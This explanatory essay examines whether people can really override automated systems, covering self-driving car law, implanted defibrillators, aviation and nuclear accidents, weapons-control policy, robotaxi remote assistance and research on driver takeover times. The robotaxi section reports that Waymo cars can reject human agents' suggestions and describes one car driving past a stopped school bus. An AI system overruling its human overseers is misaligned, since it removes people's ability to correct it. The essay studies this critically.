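Germany's Road Traffic Act, as quoted in Haufe's *Verkehrsvorschriften*, also counts as a driver anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle. This does not settle whether the driver did anything wrong. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament's research service, she may turn her attention away from the traffic until the car prompts her to take over or she should notice that it can no longer handle the situation. If there is a crash, the law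 presumes that she was at fault, but she can escape that liability by proving that she took proper care. Under the start-button argument, she would be liable however careful she was, because she activated the system.

The American definitions are also limited in scope. Florida's applies to the traffic chapter and California's to the division of the code on autonomous vehicles, so neither by itself determines who must compensate an injured cyclist. In *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, the Florida attorney Vivien Smatko (2026) found no reported decision in the state on injuries from fully autonomous vehicles as of June 2026.

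### The robotaxi passenger and the owner of an empty car

A robotaxi passenger asks for a trip to the airport but not for any manoeuvre on the way. Calderonio suggests that the destination works as a self-driving car's start button, which would make the passenger the person who starts the car. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, however, a passenger can summon a car and enter a destination without engaging the technology, and choosing the destination is not part of the moment-to-moment driving task.

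The regulator's view is more convincing. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport isn't to blame if he runs a red light, though she might be if she told him to run it. If software replaces the driver, she knows no more about the next manoeuvre and has no more say in it. She requested the trip, and she can be at fault for her own decisions, such as opening a door into a cyclist's path.

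If a robotaxi rider sits in the back and the driver's seat is empty, the operator under California law must be someone else who engaged the system, presumably the robotaxi company. If she sits behind the wheel, the wording of the California Vehicle Code appears to make her the operator even if she touches nothing. That would be an odd result, and it conflicts with the California DMV's definition of a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle.

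She may also be able to stop the car. In Germany, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste of the Bundestag, occupants of a driverless car must be able to switch off the driving function at any time, and the car then stops in as safe a place as possible. This lets her end the journey, but it does not give her a duty to watch the road or a way to correct a single lane change.

If a man calls his empty self-driving car from his garage to the railway station, he is its operator in California, because no one is in the driver's seat and he engaged the system. In Florida, the system is the operator. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Driver" defined* (2025), the person who engages an automated driving system is the driver, unless the vehicle is fully autonomous and that person is a natural person who doesn't own it. The man is therefore the driver in Nevada. The exception covers a robotaxi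 passenger, but it would also cover the man's sister if she borrowed the car and called it to the station in the same way.

Nevada has therefore stopped treating activation as sufficient. It makes sense to consider ownership as well, because an owner can keep the sensors clean, replace worn tyres, install updates and decline to send the car out in a snowstorm. If he neglects these things and someone gets hurt, he may well deserve blame, and it makes little difference who started the car. But if he has done all of them and the car pulls out in front of a cyclist while he is somewhere else, he could not have seen the cyclist or stopped the car. Calling him the driver is still useful because it gives the police and the cyclist's lawyer a named person to deal with, but it doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

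### Consent given years ahead

Calderonio leaves open whether a person who starts a process is responsible for harm it does months or years later. The case fits badly into the usual legal and moral categories of intent, fault and causation, even though it is tempting to call the person responsible. Doctors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A patient agrees once to an implanted defibrillator, which may not deliver its first shock until years later.

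A patient with an implanted defibrillator agrees to let it monitor her heartbeat and shock her whenever the rhythm meets criteria that a cardiologist has programmed. She has to consent in advance because these rhythms can make her unconscious within seconds. She has no button to stop a shock, so it is harder for her to refuse the next one than to have all future shocks turned off. A clinician can turn them off permanently with a programming device, as some patients ask near the end of life, or suspend them by holding a magnet over most models.

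Defibrillators worn as a vest offer a veto. The vest sounds an alarm, and a patient who is awake can hold down buttons to prevent the shock. A patient who fails to press them has probably passed out and needs the shock, so a lack of response means much more here than it does in a car that counts down to a lane change. *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin et al., 2018) reported that, of 1,524 heart-attack patients assigned a vest, 20 received an appropriate shock and nine received an inappropriate one, meaning a shock when the heart was not in a dangerous rhythm.

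Inappropriate shocks are more common with implanted devices, which patients keep for much longer. Knops and colleagues followed 849 patients for about four years in *Subcutaneous or Transvenous Defibrillator Therapy* (2020). Roughly 10% of those with a lead under the skin and 7% of those with a lead through a vein had at least one inappropriate shock. Friedman and colleagues (2022) found a rate of almost 10% in less than a year with a newer design whose lead sits behind the breastbone.

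How often an implanted defibrillator treats a patient unnecessarily depends largely on its settings. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss and colleagues (2012) assigned 1,500 patients to different programming. With conventional settings, 20% received an unnecessary shock or burst of rapid pacing. When the device waited longer or reacted only to faster rhythms, the figure was 4% or 5%. The patient therefore consents to a class of actions, but the cardiologist and the manufacturer decide what that class includes.

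Automated insulin delivery involves thousands of small actions. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. With most systems the user still enters the carbohydrates in a meal, so she commands some doses while the machine initiates others. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Russell and colleagues tested a system that needs less input from the user. She enters her body weight and announces whether a meal is her usual size, larger or smaller, and the device calculates every dose.

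She can suspend the pump, but insulin already under her skin keeps working for hours, so she may have to eat sugar to counteract it. Wrong doses are hard to count, because exercise or a badly described meal can cause low blood sugar, as can the program. In the 13-week trial, there were 17.7 severe episodes of low blood sugar per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. Average blood sugar improved with the device. Sensor faults are a separate danger. In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, and reported 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. These figures cover everyone who wore the sensors, whether a pump or the wearer chose the dose.

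Consent to a class of actions can cover a mistaken one. If the patient's doctor told her that about one patient in ten gets an unnecessary shock, and she accepted that risk for protection against sudden death, then an unnecessary shock is bad luck and nobody has wronged her. But she did not agree to a carelessly chosen threshold or a faulty batch of sensors, and her consent doesn't excuse the people responsible for them. Her consent limits her complaint against others, but it doesn't make the shock her own doing or her fault.

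The driver who switches on a lane-changing system also gives permission, and she can accept some risk to herself in the same way. But the overtaking manoeuvre mostly endangers the motorcyclist, who did not agree to it.

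## What a human needs for a real power to override

The motorcyclist never agreed to the manoeuvre, so he depends partly on the driver being able to stop it. Her power to stop it can take several forms, which protect him to different degrees.

If a car needs its driver's approval to overtake a lorry, her silence keeps it behind the lorry, whereas if she has only a veto, her silence lets it pull out. Overriding the car once it is crossing the line takes more skill than refusing a proposal, because she has to steer a better course herself. Switching the system off prevents later manoeuvres but doesn't undo the current one, and if she does it halfway across the line, nobody is steering until she takes the wheel.

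A manufacturer can build all of these powers into a car and still leave the driver unable to use them. She needs notice that the machine is about to act, a view of the situation, an understanding of what the machine is doing, the authority to interfere, a control that works, and enough time to act.

### Six ways to lose a veto

Accidents usually have several causes, but in some cases one of these conditions was missing while the others were largely in place.

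In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on autopilot when the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The navigation unit began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated the change only with a brief chirp and some small letters on a display. For about 34 hours the officers had a working helm and full authority to use it, but they did not notice that anything needed correcting. They also missed other clues, including a buoy they never sighted. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course.

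At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators knew that something was wrong but could not tell what. The valve's indicator light went out when the control system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve moved, and no instrument showed the water level over the core. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators cut them back because a gauge suggested that the system was too full. The operators had the authority, the switches and more than two hours, but they overrode a correct automatic response because they could not see the reactor's condition, and part of the core melted.

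Two Lion Air flights in October 2018 show how much an override depends on the crew's understanding of the problem. A faulty sensor on a Boeing 737 MAX caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manual. The first crew, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, used two switches to cut power to the motor that was moving the tail, and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew flying the same aircraft did not find this remedy, although the switches were within reach, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people.

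In January 1996, the operator of a Washington Metro train lacked the authority to override its computer control, although the train had a manual mode. Metro's management had made automatic operation the rule in all weathers. On a snowy night, the train overran one platform, then later slid past the end of the platform at Shady Grove station and hit a parked train, killing the operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, criticised the managers for not letting staff use their own judgement.

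In April 2010, the satellite company Intelsat's Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands but kept transmitting, and it drifted past other satellites whose signals it could disrupt. Intelsat's engineers knew exactly where it was and had months to act, and lacked only a working control. Their commands had no effect until the satellite's batteries ran down in December and it restarted.

The crew of the US frigate *Jarrett* lacked the time to override their ship's automatic gun. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the gun, a Phalanx designed to shoot down missiles, fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship *Missouri*. A few rounds hit the *Missouri*. The crew had switched the gun on and could switch it off, but a burst lasts only seconds.

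Designers can't always improve one condition without weakening another. If the car announces a lane change ten seconds ahead, the driver has plenty of time to override it, but an approaching motorcycle may not be in her mirror yet. With two seconds' notice, she can see the traffic that matters but may be too slow to act, since reaction times vary widely.

### What traffic law says about the driver's controls

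The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Most European countries have joined it, but the United States has not. Once cars could steer themselves for short periods, lawyers disagreed about whether they complied. Member countries therefore amended Article 8, and the change was accepted in October 2015, according to the United Nations treaty record.

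The new paragraph, 5bis, accepts a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if the system complies with international rules on vehicle construction, such as the UN regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that meets the construction rules therefore satisfies the paragraph even if the driver cannot override it. Summaries often mention only the second condition, which makes the treaty sound like a guarantee of human control. The second condition is easy to meet, since an off switch is enough and the paragraph does not mention giving the driver notice or time to act.

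Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, goes further. According to the text published by the United Nations, the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose rules apply to the system. The UK government (2021) told Parliament that the amendment would let countries allow such systems while still regulating their safety.

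The article has no override condition. Under the treaty, each country can decide whether anyone in a self-driving car needs a brake pedal. One of the international rules the article refers to will be UN Regulation 185, on the approval of automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as adopted in June and covering cars, buses and lorries.

Article 34bis does not apply to the car behind the lorry. The convention, as reproduced by Overheid.nl (2022), a Dutch government website, defines an "automated driving system" as one that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control includes monitoring the road and responding to events, and the driver of this car still has to do both herself.

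A driver's power to override comes mainly from UN Regulation 171. The original 2024 text gives her the right to override the system at any time and specifies how each control must work. If she brakes harder than the system is braking, it must give way and must not resume control of the speed until she takes a separate action. If she presses the accelerator, it gives way and then resumes. She must be able to override the steering by turning the wheel with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The system may stay active throughout, provided that her input has priority, so steering back into her lane stops a lane change but may not switch off the system that started it.

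The regulation is vaguer about notice. It requires "sufficient" notice, and at least three seconds "where possible". At 130 km/h the car covers about 108 metres in that time. The notice must include something visual, but the dashboard does not count as a relevant place to look when the system checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road. If the message appears there, she has to look away from the road to read it. She can then count as attentive again after facing the road for as little as a fifth of a second, though the manufacturer must require longer if the situation calls for it. She could therefore spend very little of the three seconds looking in the mirror. Sounds or vibrations would help, because she can notice them without moving her eyes.

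The driver's view of the situation gets the least attention. The system needs sensors that reach far enough to the front, side and rear, and it must inform the driver of its status, limits, failures and intended manoeuvres, but it need not show her what the sensors have found in the next lane. If the car has detected the motorcycle but misjudged its speed, a display showing the motorcycle would give her a chance to catch the mistake.

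### The AI Act's oversight rule mostly bypasses cars

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule on human control for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

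The article covers understanding, authority and working controls well, but it never mentions how much time the overseer should have. Overseeing a system "effectively" arguably requires enough time to react, and a court might agree. The article also requires the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". That qualification is sensible for an implanted defibrillator, since a patient who is losing consciousness can't use a stop button and might die if she had just pressed one. But it also lets a manufacturer argue that a weak veto is appropriate because a stronger one would be inconvenient.

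Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

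Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so Article 14 will apply directly to high-risk AI in them, although the Commission may limit it where medical law already gives equal protection. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 isn't one of them.

The Act can still influence car rules indirectly. When the Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. *Article 107* sets this duty for vehicle approval law, and *Article 109* repeats it for general vehicle safety law. A carmaker could not avoid such rules by calling automatic overtaking a convenience feature, because the July amendments count any AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. But this duty falls on the Commission, so the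 woman behind the lorry could not rely on it in a claim against the manufacturer.

### Weapons and the short veto

The AI Act exempts military systems. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether a brief chance to veto a weapon's action amounts to human control.

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* adapts research on how people supervise machines into five levels of control over an attack. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, wrote the guide as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

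| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
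| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's case against giving operators only a short time to veto an attack begins with psychology. People can reason quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and under time pressure they can only do the first. When they reason this way, they settle on one interpretation, invent intentions to fit it, tend to accept suggestions and ignore evidence that isn't in front of them. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks like a fighter until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. An operator with ten seconds to veto an attack on this man will probably not check what he is shooting at.

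Sharkey's legal argument is stronger because it does not depend on how well people think under pressure. Under the laws of war, soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is one. Under a veto, the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates, so a person can be attacked while their status is still in doubt.

Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is less convincing. He relies on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, those who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. The experiment shows that approval can become a habit, but not that it always does. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control are awareness of the target area, the ability to notice changes, active mental involvement, time to deliberate and a quick way to abort.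 An officer who spends twenty minutes checking a single proposed target could meet all of them, while one who picks from a ranked list in ten seconds would not, so the conditions are a better test than the levels. Philosophers have since developed "meaningful human control" into a wider theory that also covers a machine's designers.

Sharkey cites two shootdowns by US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq as an example of what a fast veto leads to. He dates them to 2004, but they happened in 2003. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew, and on 2 April another shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

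According to the British military inquiry into the first shooting, the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked its communication links to other units, which might have corrected the error. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. That sounds more like hurried approval than a veto, so the case supports Sharkey's worry about level 3 at least as well as his point about level 4. More time would probably have helped, because the inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew also lacked a view of the situation, and looking at the same wrong symbol for longer might not have helped much by itself.

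Armed forces reply that some attacks leave no time for approval. A missile flying just above the waves may appear over a ship's horizon less than 30 km away. At 300 metres per second it reaches the ship in about a minute and a half, and at three times the speed of sound in about half a minute. A last-ditch gun such as Phalanx, which reaches about 1.5 km, has roughly five seconds to hit the slower missile. If an officer had to approve each burst, the ship would often be hit first.

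This argument holds up well for a ship defending itself against missiles. An incoming missile has nobody on board, so the presumption of civilian status matters less, and waiting could get the crew killed. The danger is that the weapon mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as happened with the Tornado. The important human decision is therefore the earlier one to switch the weapon to automatic, and the officer who makes it should know what friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. The argument does not apply to a drone searching for people to attack, because its operators can usually wait or call off the mission.

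The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every target. Autonomous weapons normally need a special review by senior officials. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the systems do not target people. The word "appropriate" lets the policy cover both a ship's gun and a bomber, but it also makes a breach hard to prove, because the directive sets no minimum for notice, information or time.

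At the United Nations, states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group had a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. A draft from 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American wording with that of states wanting stricter limits. Under the consensus rule, any state, including those developing these weapons, can block an agreement.

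### What robotaxi staff can and cannot stop

A robotaxi has no driver to override it. The companies' own statements describe a much smaller role for control-room staff than the power to override that people often assume they have.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With about one agent for every 43 cars, constant supervision would be impossible. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that the agents do not passively watch live video. In a letter quoted in TechYes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines* (2026), Waymo wrote that they give advice "only when requested" by the driving system.

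An agent gets notice only when the software detects that it needs help. If a Waymo car's software has high confidence in a wrong estimate, such as the speed of a motorcycle, the car can change lanes without requesting help, and the agents have no chance to veto the manoeuvre.

Waymo's remote assistance workers have limited authority even when the car requests help. The car can reject their suggestions, so the machine has a veto over the human. The workers do not steer or drive, and only the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

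Distance also adds delay. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad, according to Particle.news. Video has to reach the agent and the answer has to travel back, so an exchange with the Philippines takes about half a second, plus the time the agent needs to think. A car at 50 km/h covers seven metres in that half second. The delay hardly matters when a car is waiting at a confusing junction, but it would matter a great deal in an emergency.

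Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other American companies about their remote staff, and described the work as giving approvals or clarifications when the driving system meets a confusing situation. The acceptable delay varied by company, which suggested to the investigators that each was setting its own safety threshold. All seven said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubted this because of an NTSB investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (TechYes, 2026) mentions an incident in Austin, Texas, linked to remote agents, in which a Waymo drove past a school bus that had its stop arm out.

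Remote staff can, however, delay a car that is waiting for their answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent remote staff requests for confirmation before crossing. The company said that the surge of requests had delayed the answers and that the waiting cars had added to the congestion. It suspended the service in the city until the power came back.

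## How much time people need to override, and how much they get

To override a machine in time, a person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, and the action then has to take effect. All of this must happen between the first sign of trouble and the harm. How early the person must act depends partly on the machine, because brakes need distance to stop a vehicle and an aircraft's nose takes time to come up.

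Suppose a driver assistance system is steering a car along a motorway at 110 km/h. The van ahead swerves out of the lane and uncovers a broken-down car 100 metres away, and the system does not brake. On a dry road, hard braking takes about 7 metres per second off the speed every second. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, the braking distance is

30.6² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 67 metres.

That leaves 33 metres for everything the driver does before the brakes bite, and the car covers 33 metres in about 1.1 seconds.

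If she needs 2.7 seconds, the car travels more than 80 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits the broken-down car at about 94 km/h. If she needs 3.3 seconds, it hits at full speed. A delay of a second or two raises the impact speed so much because a braking car loses most of its speed in the second half of its stopping distance. On a wet road, where braking might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 117 metres to stop, so even an instant reaction would not prevent the crash.

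The same driver, still needing 2.7 seconds, could have stopped in time if she had seen the obstacle from 149 metres away, or if the car had been travelling at 83 km/h. Carmakers can therefore give drivers more time through longer-range sensors or lower speeds, which is more dependable than relying on them to react quickly.

### What the takeover experiments found

The 2.7 seconds come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The 520 average times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45.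 The standard deviation describes how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers differed.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance matters. The last column below applies their estimates to the broken-down car 100 metres ahead.

| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
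| Urgent request with a sound, at level 3 or above, driver watching a fixed screen | 2.15 s | 77 km/h |
| The same, but at level 2 | 1.62 s | 54 km/h |
| The same as the top row, but with other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 91 km/h |
| The same as the top row, but the request makes no sound | 2.66 s | 93 km/h |
| The same as the top row, but the driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 95 km/h |

Even the level 2 driver is half a second too slow on average.

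Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to take control when there was no emergency. In a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system, then took control when prompted. The median for undistracted drivers was 4.56 seconds, according to Digital Trends. Responses ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers with a newspaper were slower and varied more.

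Other reported times are much shorter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles. Manufacturers' figures of this kind usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly ordinary drivers take over.

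All these studies measure time only until the driver's first action. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined what happens next on real roads. They collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with level 2 assistance and selected 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average safety margin kept shrinking for about 1.2 seconds.

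A margin keeps falling until the car brakes hard enough to reverse the trend, which takes longer than reaching the pedal, so the continued fall does not mean that drivers made things worse. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts had resolved after about 2.1 seconds, but that roughly a quarter had not resolved after five. Measuring only the time until the driver touches a control therefore leaves out part of the time an override needs. The dataset covers only drivers who took over, so it contains no cases in which a driver should have intervened but never did.

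### Why an average misleads

If nine drivers respond in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9 seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds. A car that gives every driver 3 seconds allows more than the average, but too little for one driver in ten.

Real takeover times have this lopsided shape. Nobody can respond in much less than a second, but a few people take very long. Liang and colleagues warn that a system designed around the mean gives these slow responders too little time. Zhang and colleagues add that crashes may come from extreme responses, such as those slower than 99.999% of the rest, which might happen when the driver is asleep. If a carmaker's customers had to take control ten million times a year, 100 of their responses would be that slow. Experimenters also tend to leave out participants who never respond, because there is no response time to record, and this makes the averages look better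 than they should.

Slow response times can also overstate how long people need. Participants in an experiment with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that drivers generally take longer when they have longer, since they use the time to check the mirrors and settle into position. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but had no reason to hurry, so that time is a poor estimate of what a person needs in an emergency. It is still a good reason to allow more than a few seconds for a routine handover, such as one before a motorway exit. Eriksson warned that allowing seven seconds in such routine situations could lead drivers to swerve or brake harshly.

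Takeover times are also shorter after an alarm than without one. Without an alarm, drivers have to notice the problem themselves, which can take any length of time if the car is drifting gently or has failed to detect a vehicle ahead. In studies that tested both conditions, a takeover request cut the average time by about 0.6 seconds. Across all 129 studies, the mean was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). But the studies without a request were mostly about level 2 cars, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching, so the comparison within studies is more trustworthy.

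Even the "no alarm" experiments are easier than real driving, because the researchers start timing at an event that participants can see, and participants know they are in a takeover experiment. Eriksson and Stanton's takeover requests came at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at 100 km/h, they came 30 to 60 seconds after the automated driving began. The woman behind the lorry had gone twenty minutes without incident. Most drivers who face a real emergency are also facing their first, and Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

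Real alarms may also come too late to help. In real-car tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that when two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping, they issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Hardly anybody can respond that quickly, so a driver who waited for the request would respond too late to keep the car in its lane.

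### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The person in the driver's seat may watch a film on the car's display until the car issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). Under the 01 series of amendments, the car must keep driving after the request and escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop, but it normally may not begin stopping until at least 10 seconds after the request.

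The car must wait 10 seconds for the driver to respond before it starts braking to a stop, though people often describe this as giving her 10 seconds to avoid a crash. For an event that the car can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if she does nothing. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. It then needs at least another 163 metres to stop, because it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come more than half a kilometre ahead, a distance the car takes about 19 seconds to cover, including braking.

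From 113 km/h, the car could have stopped about 18 seconds after the request, some 8 seconds before Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took control. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, especially if it has stopped in its lane, but much less dangerous than a moving car with nobody in control.

The regulation does not guarantee the driver 10 seconds after an unplanned event or a severe failure, when a driver would most want them. For an unplanned event, it requires only that the request come as soon as the car detects the event, which might leave three seconds or one. The driver does not have to rescue the car in that time, because the system must brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent, and may swerve if appropriate. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the car may start its emergency stop at once, and UNECE accepts that the car may no longer be able to meet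 all the requirements.

Ten seconds is a reasonable time to allow for an orderly handover. Researchers have often tested seven, but some studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic after seven seconds. The reviewed studies recommend 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from these recommendations and found an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The buffer gives drivers time to understand the situation and get the car under steady control.

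The driver with more responsibility gets less time. The woman behind the lorry may get only three seconds' notice of a lane change, while a driver under Regulation 157 can be watching a film and normally gets at least 10 seconds. The justification is that the supervising driver already knows what is around her and can respond sooner, but in Zhang and colleagues' model the advantage of level 2 is only about half a second. Three seconds is enough for her only if she has been following the traffic in the left lane before the notice appears.

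### Thirty minutes in a reactor control room

Nuclear regulators assume much less of people. A designer who must show that a reactor can survive an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, may not rely on operators to act for a set time after the event that starts it. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets this time at 30 minutes in its reference levels for existing reactors. Safety functions must start automatically or work passively so that operators don't need to act during that time, and the designer must justify any exception. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise expects automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about half an hour. American practice has traditionally allowed shorter times, often about 10 minutes for a simple action in the control room.

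The reason is that diagnosis takes time. An operator can press a button in a second, but must first work out which one, while dozens of instruments change at once. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling less than five minutes into the accident. The 30-minute rule would not have stopped them, since it limits what a designer may rely on and leaves operators free to act early or wrongly. But it does prevent designs that require operators to guess quickly.

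The rule is expensive because a reactor that needs no help for half an hour must have spare pumps, large water tanks, backup power and automatic controls to run them. It is practical because control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, and equipment that starts itself can remove the remaining heat. No car can carry enough equipment to handle every situation by itself for half an hour, but a carmaker can apply the same principle by designing the car to stay safe if the driver does nothing for the first 10 seconds. Regulation 157 mostly takes this approach. Level 2 systems rely on the driver from the first instant, which a nuclear regulator would call "taking credit for" immediate operator action.

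### Four seconds in a Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also relied on pilots to act quickly. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in the Lion Air crash, tilted the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement in about a second and start to counter it within another three, in line with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. A US House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

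Four seconds was optimistic, but the repeated activations were a bigger problem than the crews' first reactions. One activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little under 10 seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the faulty sensor still showed a high nose. Boeing had judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because it expected pilots to bring the tail fully back each time.

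On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times over about six minutes. He then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the switch more briefly each time. The tail moved further out of position with each cycle until neither pilot could hold the nose up.

Each time the captain used the thumb switch, he passed the four-second test, but the switch gave him only a few seconds. Ending the problem required cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, and to know that, the crew had to work out what was causing the movement. The same faulty sensor was also shaking the control column and setting off airspeed and altitude warnings, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing's estimate covered the time to react to a symptom but not the time the crew needed to find the cause while MCAS kept interrupting them.

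An Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a different part of the time test in March 2019. They noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted correctly, but their action could no longer take effect. Pilots had heard about MCAS by then, and this crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail roughly 40 seconds after the first activation. The tail was already far out of position, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual backup wheel. They appear to have restored the power to use the thumb switch, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

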